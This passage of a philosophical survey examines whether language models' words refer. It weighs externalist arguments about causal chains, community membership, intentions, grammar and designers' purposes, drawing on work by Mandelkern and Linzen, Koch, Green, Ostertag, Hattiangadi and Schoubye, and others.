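Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to answer the claim that a model's words can't refer because the model has only ever received strings of symbols. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can refer to something without having any substantive true beliefs about it, any experience of it, or the ability to recognise it.
2. What a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers, whether or not the person using it knows that history.
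3. The words in a language model's training text have histories of this kind.
4. Therefore, isolation from the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring, provided that the model belongs to the community.

Suppose a model trains on the same false sentence about Peano that Luke read, and then repeats the mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with critics that bare shapes don't determine reference, but they point out that the model's input consists of shapes that people have already used to refer to things. Neither the model nor Luke can detect this history, and Luke wrongly thinks that the history of "Peano" leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

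Mandelkern and Linzen defend the conditional conclusion and give some reasons to think that models belong to the community, but they don't claim to prove that models' words refer. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that models' words can refer even if models aren't members. The second premise has critics too, including Ostertag (2025), who argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history doesn't generally explain why it refers to what it does.

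The first premise may also be weaker than the argument needs. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could tell either from a bus. To apply to a text-trained model, the premise has to be true of someone who has no contact with anything their words are about. Putnam, though an externalist, denied that a machine in that position could refer.

### How similar is Izzy to a language model?

Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen, is supposed to be an example of someone in that position. If he does refer to Peano, externalism can explain how, because the screen connects him with a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

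No real person has learned a language in such isolation. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from early childhood, but her teacher could spell "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Mandelkern and Linzen ask us to suppose that Izzy learns to use the screen anyway. Someone who shares Bender's view of the Thai library might doubt that he could. But language models have become fluent using only text, which makes it easier to accept that a sufficiently good learner could.

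The analogy would be closer if nobody had answered Izzy while he was learning. Suppose the screen shows him one document after another, pausing before each word so that he can guess it. After many years, someone lets him send a message, and he writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". It still seems plausible that he is referring to Peano. People often learn names from books whose authors they can't question, so the lack of conversation doesn't seem decisive.

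Suppose that the chamber contains a machine instead of Izzy, and that it sends exactly the same messages. Many people would be less confident that these messages were about Peano, presumably because they assume that Izzy has thoughts and wants to say something, but aren't willing to assume this about the machine. If so, the original example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but leaves open whether lacking a mind does. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, since they use Izzy only to argue about isolation. Their argument then depends on what it takes to belong to a community of speakers.

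### Belonging to a community of speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen count models like ChatGPT as members mainly because they talk and interact in ordinary ways, and so seem closer to Luke than to the ants. This is rather weak evidence by the standards of externalism, on which Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, not because Luke is fluent. Davidson's Swampman would be as fluent as anyone despite having no history. A better reason is that a model prints "Peano" *because* people used the word to talk about him, which is also true of Luke but not of the ants.

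Perhaps a member must also be able to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", even though these inferences don't fix what a word refers to. In the Twin Earth example, people on both planets would draw the same inferences from "There is water in this glass", but their word "water" refers to different things. Mandelkern and Linzen don't think this requirement is much of a threat to the claim that language models can refer, because the models are good at learning connections between words. They leave open whether members also need some minimal intention to use words as the community does.

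Another difficulty is that a model learns from many communities at once. "Football" refers to one game in Manchester and another in Dallas, and the model's training text includes both uses. In an early version of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this might make much of a model's reference indeterminate, but add that people have the same problem to a lesser degree. The surrounding words often help. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", other sentences in its answer may show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird. Mandelkern and Linzen also cite evidence that BERT's internal vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense.

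DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006), in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, had already applied externalism to computers that talk, but they thought that belonging to a language community required more. Their example was their own program, COREF, which is designed to get a person to pick out one of several shapes on a screen. It counts any rectangle as a square if its length divided by its width is no more than 1 + ε, where ε is a small allowance for measurement error. In one conversation it calls a rectangle "a square". The user says "there is no square", but COREF ignores this and answers that the square is solid.

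DeVault and colleagues deny that COREF means *square* by "square", but not because its definition is inaccurate or because it lacks perceptual experience. People have the same shortcomings. Someone who has never seen an elm, and who wrongly thinks that elms are never more than 30 metres tall, can still ask "Is that an elm?" and be asking about elms. DeVault and colleagues think we shouldn't hold a machine to a standard by which many people's words would also be meaningless.

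DeVault and colleagues think COREF lacks a commitment to keeping its use of "square" in line with other people's. A speaker can borrow a word's meaning from someone else, but then has to take account of new evidence about what the word stands for. They call this *societal grounding*, and describe an improved COREF that would ask "isn't the solid one a square?" and adjust ε when the user said no.

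Current chatbots do much better than COREF by this standard, since they usually detect when a user disputes a word and can change how they use it for the rest of the conversation, though the change doesn't normally last beyond that. Pretraining is a partial substitute for lasting correction, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights towards the way people write. But it gives no special weight to experts' usage, and a mistake in thousands of documents may have more influence than a correction in one.

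### Butlin on chatbots and bare language models

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued on externalist grounds that chatbots could share our concepts but that bare language models such as GPT-3 could not. He starts from the idea that what a system's internal states represent depends on what the system is for. A medical chatbot is meant to find out what is wrong with someone and recommend what to do. To do this well, it needs internal states that keep track of rashes and headaches. Its lack of experience with rashes then doesn't matter much, because it can defer to people's use of "rash" just as Putnam deferred to other people's use of "beech".

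GPT-3's function, by contrast, was to continue text. Butlin thought it therefore needed to represent only words and how they go together. It might correctly answer that Richard I was king of England immediately before John, but Butlin thought this could be because it represented sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common.

Butlin disagrees with Mandelkern and Linzen less than he seems to. His argument is about a system's concepts, and so about its internal states, while theirs is about the words it produces. GPT-3's word "rash" could refer to rashes through the word's history even if none of GPT-3's internal states were about rashes. Michael's unit tests are also a reason to doubt that predicting text requires only information about text. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since changed his position.

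The distinction between chatbots and bare models is also less sharp than it was in 2021, since most chatbots are now language models that have had further training. Grindrod finds it odd to suppose that this extra training could be what gives a model's words meaning, because pretraining is responsible for most of what makes the models impressive. GPT-3 produced apparently meaningful text without any training on human feedback. This objection has weakened as developers have come to rely more on training after pretraining. The stage that contributes most to a model's abilities also may not be the one that gives its words meaning, just as a short conversation can teach you whom a name refers to even if it took you years to learn to read.

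### Removing the human-centred conditions

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, agree that externalism is the right approach to AI but think existing versions contain "crippling anthropocentric biases". Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies a woman called Lucie as a high credit risk. They argue that to find out what its output means, you have to look at how people use it and not only at its computations, just as you can't find out why a banknote is valuable by examining only its threads. But Kripke's conditions don't seem to fit SmartCredit, which has never pointed at anything and doesn't intend to use a term as its teachers did.

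Cappelen and Dever's solution is to look for a more general pattern, of which human naming is only one example. They suggest that training can take the place of a baptism. People label many past borrowers as high or low risk, and the training rewards SmartCredit for matching the labels. Its output is then about being high risk because of how it was trained.

Different ways of filling in the details can give different results. If a programmer labels a few borrowers incorrectly, SmartCredit's output could be about the property the programmer had in mind or about whatever the labelled borrowers really have in common. The method of scoring might matter too. Suppose that a borrower is in fact high risk, and SmartCredit lowers its probability for this from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier score, a common measure of error, rises only from 1.9602 to about 1.9960, while another, the log-loss score, rises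 from 2 to 3 (using base-10 logarithms). On a theory based on the Brier score, the output might stand for *high risk*, while on one based on log-loss it might stand for some more complicated property.

Cappelen and Dever propose to choose whichever theory gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. They accept that the choice can depend on what those people plan to do with the output. This seems a serious problem, because the same output from the same program might then stand for different properties in two banks with different lending policies.

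Cappelen and Dever's idea of training as a baptism gives an awkward result when applied directly to a language model. In pretraining, the "label" for each piece of text is the next token that someone wrote. If a system's outputs are about whatever its labels track, the model's outputs would seem to be about text, not apples. Someone who thinks the model's words refer to things like apples would do better to rely on the other part of Kripke's picture, in which speakers pass on words that already refer to something. Cappelen and Dever leave some hard questions about this part open. If a program learns to detect cancer and then continues to adjust its own categories, it may eventually sort cases very differently from the doctors who labelled its training examples. It might have become better at detecting cancer, or its output might now stand for something else, just as "Madagascar" came to name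 a different place.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that standard externalism fits language models well enough without such revisions. Whether they are right depends largely on Kripke's condition about intentions. If the condition only describes how humans happen to pass on names, we can look for something in a model that serves the same function. If it is essential to passing on a name, removing it doesn't give us a more general theory of reference.

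### Grindrod's producers and consumers

Grindrod gives a different reason for not requiring too much of models. He thinks many philosophers have applied theories of what makes a *thought* be about something to language models, when they should have applied theories of what makes *words* be about something. A bare language model probably doesn't meet the usual conditions for having thoughts about the world. If trained on a complicated artificial language in which no expression stood for anything, it could presumably learn to predict that language too. But someone who uses an English word relies on a system that already has meaning, so using the word may require much less than having a thought does.

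Grindrod develops this with Evans's later distinction between two groups of people who use a name. *Producers* deal directly with the thing it refers to and can add new information about it, while *consumers* depend on what the producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to Aristotle when we use it. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of all their words. A consumer could change how people use a name, as an influential historian might by spreading a false story about Aristotle, but a model couldn't maintain the original connection between the name and the thing.

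On this view, critics of language models are partly right. Without people who have dealt with apples, a model's word "apple" would have no reference to inherit. But if Evans is right about consumers, this dependence doesn't mean that the word fails to refer.

Evans thought that a consumer has to take in some of the information that goes with a name. As evidence that models do this, Grindrod cites studies in which pretrained models classified names with some success. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, the model has to identify Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. This shows that models have information of the right sort, though critics could reply that it is only more information about how words go together. Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name. Grindrod considers a version of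 the theory without this requirement, so the view he defends isn't quite Evans's.

Grindrod's second theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who compares words to biological traits. People continue to reproduce a word because its earlier uses helped speakers and hearers. Its meaning depends on this line of descent, and no particular mental state has to accompany each use. Training makes a model sensitive to the conditions in which people have used a word, so the word's function helps explain why the model prints it, but doesn't help explain why an ant happens to trace the same word in the sand.

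Grindrod doesn't want to say the same about a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, because he thinks its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use a word. But a bigram model prints "Peano" after "Giuseppe" only because people wrote the two words together when they were talking about him, so its word seems to descend from theirs in the same way. If so, either the bigram model's word refers to Peano too, or a word's ancestry isn't all that matters to whether it refers.

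## Whether a word's history is enough

If a word's history isn't enough to fix what it refers to, the obvious addition is Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to use the word with the same reference as the people they learned it from. Someone who names her pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't have that intention, so when she says "Napoleon is hungry", she is talking about her pet and not the emperor.

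History alone doesn't explain this. A causal chain leads from the emperor to the aardvark's name, and if Bonaparte's parents had chosen a different name for him, the aardvark would probably have a different one too. The owner's word doesn't refer to the emperor, because she decided to use it for something else. Kripke's condition rules out such cases, but it also gives critics of language models an argument that has nothing to do with sensory contact:

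1. A text-trained model's words can refer to things only by continuing chains of uses that lead back to those things.
2. To continue such a chain, whoever learns a word must intend to keep its reference.
3. Language models don't have intentions of this kind.
4. Therefore, a text-trained model's words don't refer.

### How much of an intention?

The third premise is easier to defend if the intention must be sophisticated. Mandelkern and Linzen first consider a version of the requirement on which a speaker must intend a word to refer to whatever fits her substantive beliefs. Kripke's own examples refute this version. Luke wants to say something true, so in this sense he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but he still refers to Peano. They find a thinner requirement more plausible, on which a speaker must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her community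 makes it refer to.

Even the thinner requirement has a demanding reading and a minimal one. On the demanding reading, you have to think something like "I'm using this name for whoever my community uses it for". Hardly anyone thinks this when talking about a friend, and small children can't. On the minimal reading, you need only an implicit sense of being one speaker among others and an implicit intention to use the word as they do. A two-year-old who asks for Grandma presumably has both.

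Mandelkern and Linzen say that ants obviously fail the minimal requirement and Luke obviously meets it, but that language models are a much harder case. They note that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and that models may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps predict what the writers will say next. Neither point is strong evidence that models meet the requirement. Talk of the arm's intentions may be just a manner of speaking, and representing someone else's intention isn't the same as having one. A detective can work out that a suspect intended to flee without herself intending to flee. But it is also hard to show that models fail the requirement. One would have to argue that intending requires something models lack, such as consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the matter open and ask only that we don't demand more of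 a model than we do of a child.

Millière and Buckner warn against making it too easy to count as a member of a linguistic community. They read Putnam as also requiring certain intentions, such as the intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as other speakers.

### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

If we can't tell whether models have the minimal intention, we could try to show that they don't need it. The simplest argument is that a word's history settles what it refers to, whatever anyone intends. Ostertag calls this view *naïve externalism* and argues that it fails even for people. He thinks Mandelkern and Linzen's optimism about language models depends on it, though he doesn't say they fully endorse it.

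His argument relies on a theory of explanation. When we ask why something happened, we usually have some alternative in mind. Take paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Suppose that John has paresis, while José and Maryan don't. We can explain why John has it and the other two don't by saying that he had untreated syphilis and they didn't. This is a good explanation even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, because an explanation doesn't have to guarantee the outcome. It does have to cite a difference between the cases, a condition Ostertag takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

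The history of the word "water" can explain why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, because H₂O is part of that history and XYZ isn't. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people used the word near H₂O, they also used it near oxygen. It doesn't help to say that the word "traces back" to H₂O, or that whoever first named water was standing beside some H₂O, because the same is true of oxygen.

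Perhaps the difference lies in whom speakers defer to. The whole community can't defer to itself, but it could defer to chemists. Ostertag tries this in three ways:

1. Chemists tend to use "water" when H₂O is present. But oxygen is present then too.
2. Chemists use "water" only around pure samples of H₂O, and they don't use it only around pure samples of oxygen. This would be a real difference, but chemists don't in fact speak so strictly. They ask for a glass of drinking water like everyone else.
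3. Chemists use "water" only around pure H₂O when they are communicating as scientists. But then ordinary speakers would have to defer to chemists' scientific remarks and not to their requests for a drink. It is hard to see how they could do so without any relevant beliefs or abilities, and naïve externalism is supposed to do without these.

Ostertag adds that even the third description isn't true of chemists. He cites the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who points out that a chemist preparing a warm water bath for a reaction will accept anything that is mostly H₂O with a normal mixture of isotopes. But if she is studying a reaction that is very sensitive to isotopes, she means something more exact by "water".

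One might object that someone who asks why "water" refers to H₂O may have no alternative in mind, and that a good answer to a simple question needn't rule out every alternative someone might think of later. Ostertag replies that once we notice that the word's history also leads back to oxygen, citing that history no longer explains anything. This seems right, because the same answer would explain equally well why "water" refers to oxygen, but the word doesn't refer to oxygen.

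### An old problem about naming

Ostertag's question about oxygen is a version of the *qua problem* (from the Latin for "as"), which philosophers have discussed since Kim Sterelny raised it in 1983. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, explains it with a man called Adam who meets a strange animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The animal is an elephant, but it is also a mammal, grey and loud. What makes Adam's word stand for elephants and not for mammals or loud things? The problem also affects proper names. Someone who names a kitten Felix is also in the presence of the kitten minus its hair, and nothing in their physical contact with the kitten shows which of the two the name is for.

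Sterelny and Michael Devitt concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on what the namer has in mind, not on causes alone. If Adam intends to name a species of animal, his word can't stand for loudness. This solution partly brings back the descriptions that Kripke had tried to do without, so some philosophers have looked for another. Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that ordinary facts about causes are enough. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the beaker breaks because the acid is hot, not because it is acidic. In the same way, according to Deutsch, Adam says what he does because the animal is an elephant, not because it is loud.

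Papic replies that effects usually depend on many properties. The beaker broke because the liquid was hot, but also because of the beaker's shape and the thickness of its glass. This isn't a problem when explaining why a beaker broke, since nobody expects a breakage to depend on a single property. But Adam's word has to stand for one kind of thing, and the facts about what caused him to speak leave too many candidates.

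If Papic is right, Ostertag is also right about "water", but the difficulty isn't specific to machines. It would count against language models in particular if each new user of a word had to solve the problem again. Adam may need something in mind that rules out mammals in general, but children who learn "elephant" from him don't, and a language model learns the word long after they do. We can say that a model's word "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen because the model got the word from people who used it that way. This explanation cites a difference, as Ostertag requires. It doesn't explain how those people's word came to refer to H₂O, but an explanation of borrowing doesn't have to. You can explain how Ben came to own a house by saying that his mother left it to him, without explaining how she came to own it.

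Ostertag could still ask why the model counts as borrowing a word's reference. The aardvark's owner also got "Napoleon" from people who used it for the emperor, but she didn't borrow their reference. This is a better objection to the claim that models refer than the one about oxygen, and Ostertag makes it too, since he thinks Kripke's condition is essential to Kripke's picture. Mandelkern and Linzen can count earlier speakers' intentions as part of a word's history, but that doesn't give the model intentions of its own.

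### Koch on design in place of intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that a system can borrow reference without having any intentions. Like many other writers, he assumes that language models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that people do. He says that if this assumption is wrong, the case for reference is easier to make. Fintan Mallory had objected that even if a causal chain connects a chatbot's words to its training text, the chatbot doesn't secure that chain by intentionally repeating words. Koch replies that something other than an intention can secure it.

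Koch first asks when a speaker needs to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did. Once you know a name, you mostly use it automatically. You may intend to tell a friend something about Barack Obama, but you don't also form an intention about how to use "Obama". Koch thinks it is enough that you haven't decided to use the name differently. A model without intentions can't have decided that, so it meets the condition.

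Koch agrees that learning a name does require something to connect your future use of it with other people's past use. In human beings, this could be an intention to use the name for whoever they use it for, even if you don't know who that is. In a language model, he thinks, the design provides this connection, because pretraining makes the model use words as they are used in its training text. Kripke wanted to exclude cases where someone takes a name and applies it to something else. Requiring an intention excludes such cases, and so does building a system that can't produce them. Koch notes that engineers could have trained models to depart from human usage, but they didn't.

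Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", and to words like "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball). He thinks people can introduce all of these by pointing at examples and then pass them on like names. On Evans's theory, a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Koch thinks this theory also implies that a model's names refer, if we count the model's statistics about a name as information. Those statistics come from what people wrote, so the name would refer to the main source of those people's information.

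Does the design keep a name attached to its bearer when a user gives that name to something else? Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what to feed him. The chatbot will suggest something like termites, and if its word "Napoleon" refers to anything, it refers to the aardvark. This doesn't refute Koch, who allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message, though usually only for that conversation. The chatbot is following the usage of the user, who applied an old name to something new.

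A more serious worry is that a bigram model seems to meet Koch's condition too, since it is also built to put words where people put them and can't decide to do anything else. Koch contrasts language models with a random letter generator that happens to print "Kripke was a philosopher", but a bigram model isn't random in that way. Koch could accept that its words refer, because his claim is only about what words stand for, not about whether a system understands them or is talking about anyone. People who can't accept this need a condition stronger than Koch's that doesn't require an intention.

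### Green on grammar

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that models' words refer, but not with his reasons. He thinks Koch overlooked the possibility of implicit intentions, like the ones that guide us when we walk or eat. If you asked someone who had just mentioned Obama whether she meant a particular person, she would presumably say yes. If she said she hadn't meant to refer to anyone, you would begin to doubt that she had been talking about him. So it is plausible that people need an intention every time they use a name, but one too ordinary to notice. Asking a chatbot the same question wouldn't tell us much, though, because a system trained on human conversations would probably say yes whether or not it had any intentions.

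Green also objects, for two reasons, to Koch's claim that models are built to use words "in just the same way" as in their training texts. One is that models learn words by computing vectors from statistics, which doesn't seem to be how people learn them. The other is that people do things with words that models can't. Someone whose remark ended up in the training text may have been looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or apologising, or giving a warning. A text-trained model can't see the ball and perhaps can't apologise.

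In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was describing what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that Kripke's theory was meant to show that you can refer to something you couldn't recognise. And a person who couldn't apologise or warn anyone could still refer to people by name. Both answers seem right.

But Green has an alternative, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*. Someone performs a phatic act when they utter words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not they know what the words mean. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Since "mbwa" would still refer to dogs, he might say something true without knowing what he had said. But if dust on the floor happened to form the same letters,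 they wouldn't be words, because grammar would have played no part in producing them.

Because language models are very good at grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts, and that their words therefore have their usual meanings and referents. He considers this argument simpler than Koch's, which deals only with names and words for kinds. Green's argument also applies to words like "not" and "every", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at something.

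Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin said that the speaker utters words *as* belonging to a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that she intends them to belong to it. In an example he borrows from Indrek Reiland, a fluent speaker coughs and the noise sounds exactly like "go", but the speaker hasn't said anything. In another example, from Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German poetry that he doesn't understand. Koch thinks this is a phatic act only if the soldier intends his sounds to count as a German sentence. So if models have no intentions, Green can't use phatic acts to explain how their words refer.

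The cough isn't a good test, however. The noise doesn't come from anyone's earlier use of the word "go", so Koch's theory implies that it isn't the word, whatever the person intended. A speaker's intention and a word's history usually go together, and an example that lacks both can't show which one matters. The soldier's sounds do come from earlier uses of German, and it isn't obvious that they would stop being German if he muttered them in his sleep.

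Koch has a better argument against Green. Suppose Koch makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and someone he has never heard of happens to have that name. Koch is perfectly competent in English grammar, but he isn't referring to that person. Green could answer that Koch hasn't used the person's name, and has only produced a sound like it. But if it isn't the same name, that is presumably because Koch didn't get it, even indirectly, from anyone who used it for that person. So Green still needs a word's history to determine which word someone has produced.

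One could combine the two views and say that a word refers if it has the right history and its producer is sensitive to grammar. This might exclude the bigram model, which captures very little grammar. But grammar doesn't seem to matter that much, since a toddler who speaks only one word at a time can still refer to her mother as "Mama".

### Wheeler on what the designers intended

Green and Koch agree that a model takes over words that already have referents. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler denies that this happens through Kripke's chains. He says training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference what Kant or A. J. Ayer meant. Wheeler still thinks that ChatGPT's words refer, because its designers built it to give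 true answers to questions.

Wheeler's model for this is a bank's automatic emails. He and his son are both called Samuel, and they share an email account. When a message from the bank begins "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. The general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff, together with what that Samuel wrote on a form when he opened his account, are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true without the thermostat intending anything, because it is doing what its designers made it to do.

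Wheeler's objection to the chains is weak. He relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which, according to its replies to him, repeats published accounts and doesn't come from observing itself. Those accounts do confirm that models learn from statistics. But this, like Green's first objection, is about how models learn, so Koch's answer applies here too. Counting the word "and" is also a poor comparison, because a count produces only a number, while training produces a system that writes "Peano" where people talking about Peano would write it.

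Wheeler also suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions. If so, Kripke's objections to the description theory apply. For example, if Gödel had secretly stolen his proof from Schmidt, the model's word "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt, though readers would think its answers were about Gödel.

The designers' intentions don't seem to be enough by themselves to make a model's words refer, either. The bank's record links its message to a particular Samuel, but nobody at OpenAI entered a record for Peano. At most, the engineers intended ChatGPT to use names as people do, and this intention picks out Peano only because people already use his name for him. Wheeler accepts that what a model's words mean depends on what people meant by theirs, and he thinks that nothing an accidental duplicate of a model produced would be true. So his account depends on the history of words about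 as much as Koch's does.

Koch and Wheeler differ on what happens if the engineers had some other purpose. Predicting the next word is useful for compressing text files, for example. Suppose engineers train a language model only for this, and a colleague later discovers that it can answer questions about Peano. Koch would say that the model's word "Peano" had referred to Peano all along. Wheeler would apparently have to say that it began to refer when the engineers adopted the new purpose, although neither the program nor its training had changed. Koch's answer is more plausible. Names that a model makes up are another problem for Wheeler, since no designer intended them to stand for anything in particular.

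### Reference without deference

Koch accepts that people who learn a name need something like the intention Kripke describes, but argues that machines don't. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that people don't need it either. They point out that Kripke's aardvark example shows at most that deciding to rename something can change what a word refers to. It doesn't follow that a word keeps its reference only if each new speaker intends it to.

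Cappelen and Deutsch offer counterexamples in Kripke's style. One is a fictional philosopher, loosely based on Noam Chomsky, who thinks the idea of reference is incoherent and so never intends to preserve it. Another is Alfred, an anarchist who defers to nobody. Alfred's neighbour explains that the noise at night comes from her new baby, Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and has trained himself not to form the intention that Kripke describes. But when he says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much", he is clearly talking about the baby. Someone might reply that Alfred defers in his behaviour, whatever he says. They answer that nobody has explained which behaviour this would be, and that if anyone did, Alfred would refuse to behave that way.

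Alfred's example is of limited help with language models. He has no intention about reference, but he intends to complain about the child next door, and this may be what connects his word with her. Koch assumes that a model has no intentions of any kind. So Alfred's example shows that Kripke's requirement is too strong as Kripke worded it, but not that a speaker could refer without even the minimal intention that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. The aardvark example is more useful, because it is Kripke's main illustration of why the second premise is needed, and it supports only the weaker claim that a word keeps its reference unless someone redirects it.

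Cappelen and Deutsch also reject the idea that what a word refers to depends on deference to experts. They question who the relevant experts would be, since a specialist in arthritis who speaks only Mandarin has never used the English word "arthritis", and a linguist who knows everything about the word may know nothing about the disease. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, the rest of us could still have talked about quotations. They add that Putnam's famous paper doesn't contain the word "deference". On their reading, Putnam meant only that most people have to rely on others to find out whether something is gold, not that the meaning of their word "gold" depends on this reliance. If they are right, a language model's failure to defer to chemists or botanists is no reason to deny that its words refer.

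Cappelen and Deutsch drop the intention without putting another condition in its place. They follow Timothy Williamson, who thinks that complicated causal connections make many events part of the history of one word, and that we shouldn't expect an exact definition. This is reasonable, but it makes their view hard to apply to new cases. Their view removes one reason for denying that a model's words refer, but it doesn't settle whether the connection between people's words and a model's is of the right sort.

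Mandelkern and Linzen question the third premise of the argument from intentions, since they think a model might have the minimal intention. Koch rejects the second because he thinks a system's design can replace the intention, and Cappelen and Deutsch reject it because they think nobody needs the intention. Green and Wheeler reject the first, Green because he thinks using words grammatically is enough, and Wheeler because he thinks the designers' purposes are enough. Ostertag doesn't reject any of them. He agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to how others use a word, but he doubts that either is the case.

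## Whether words can mean anything without a speaker's intentions

Kripke's condition is about how a name passes from one speaker to the next. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue more broadly that any word has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, even if its training text was meaningful.

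### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a speaker called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". They think her intentions determine whether she is talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she sees something in the window and takes it for the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If it was false, her word "bat" stood for the animal, even though her listeners all thought she meant the cricket bat.

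Other sentences leave more open, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the speaker's intention settles what she has said with them. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" is probably Maya, wearing her own glasses. But if you know that Sita needs red glasses to see distant things, you will probably take "she" to be Sita. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she is comparing him with people in general. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but is about footwear in Canadian English.

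Even if nothing settles who "she" is, "Maya" could still refer to Maya, so ambiguity alone doesn't show that all of a model's output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue more generally that any string of letters could mean almost anything, because there are endless possible languages in which people use it differently. Conventions give it a meaning in English, but the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, as with "boot". The intention isn't enough by itself, since Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians who can't work out that she means this.

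This argument shows that something has to connect a string with English rather than another possible language, but not that only an intention could do so. Nothing connects the ants' trail with English, but a model prints English words because people wrote the text it was trained on as English. Stone and Stojnić compare models with a chess program, whose output we can interpret as chess moves because of how its programmers built it, even if the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

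Stone and Stojnić think that even a human speaker's intentions don't determine which word she has used. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false about rats, although she never intended to use the word "rats". On their view, she used that word because her mind selected it while producing the sentence. When Sita says "bat", the word she intends is also the word her mind selects, because her belief about an animal leads her to select the word for the animal. The slip is a better test because the intended and selected words differ, and it counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

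The first premise is more plausible for some pronouns than for words like "bat" or "Peano". Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of language, not intentions, link pronouns to people. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", which sounds as if the speaker has called Reagan "her", even if the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. But in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" could be Stanley, if Liz joined in against him, or Phil, if she retaliated. The rules pick out a person only once something has settled how the two halves of the sentence are related, and in human speech it is natural to think that the speaker's intention settles this.

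### Intentions that nobody notices

The attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind are *implicit*, so speakers don't have to think about linguistic conventions while talking. An implicit belief is information that your mind encodes in some form other than concepts, and it shows in what you do even if you can't state it. An explicit belief is made up of concepts, and you could put it into words.

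According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in her having a system of concepts that correspond to the words she understands, including two separate concepts for "bat". Her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept explains why she says "bat", and she doesn't need any further plan.

This makes the first premise much easier to accept but the second harder to defend. If an implicit intention is an internal state that has the right content and explains an utterance, we can look inside a model for something similar. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we wouldn't find it, because of how models split up text, represent words, learn from data and choose their output.

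### What happens to a word inside a model

Tokenizers choose their chunks by how often strings of letters occur, not by what the strings mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model loses even the information about which strings are meaningful. But the model keeps the chunks in order and can put them back together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) mentions a model whose tokenizer cut "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", but which had neurons (single units of the network) that responded to the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers assemble such words, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports evidence that researchers can read the whole word from the model's state at the last chunk by the early to middle layers. People have to do something similar with speech, which has no gaps between the words. Stone and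 Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it".

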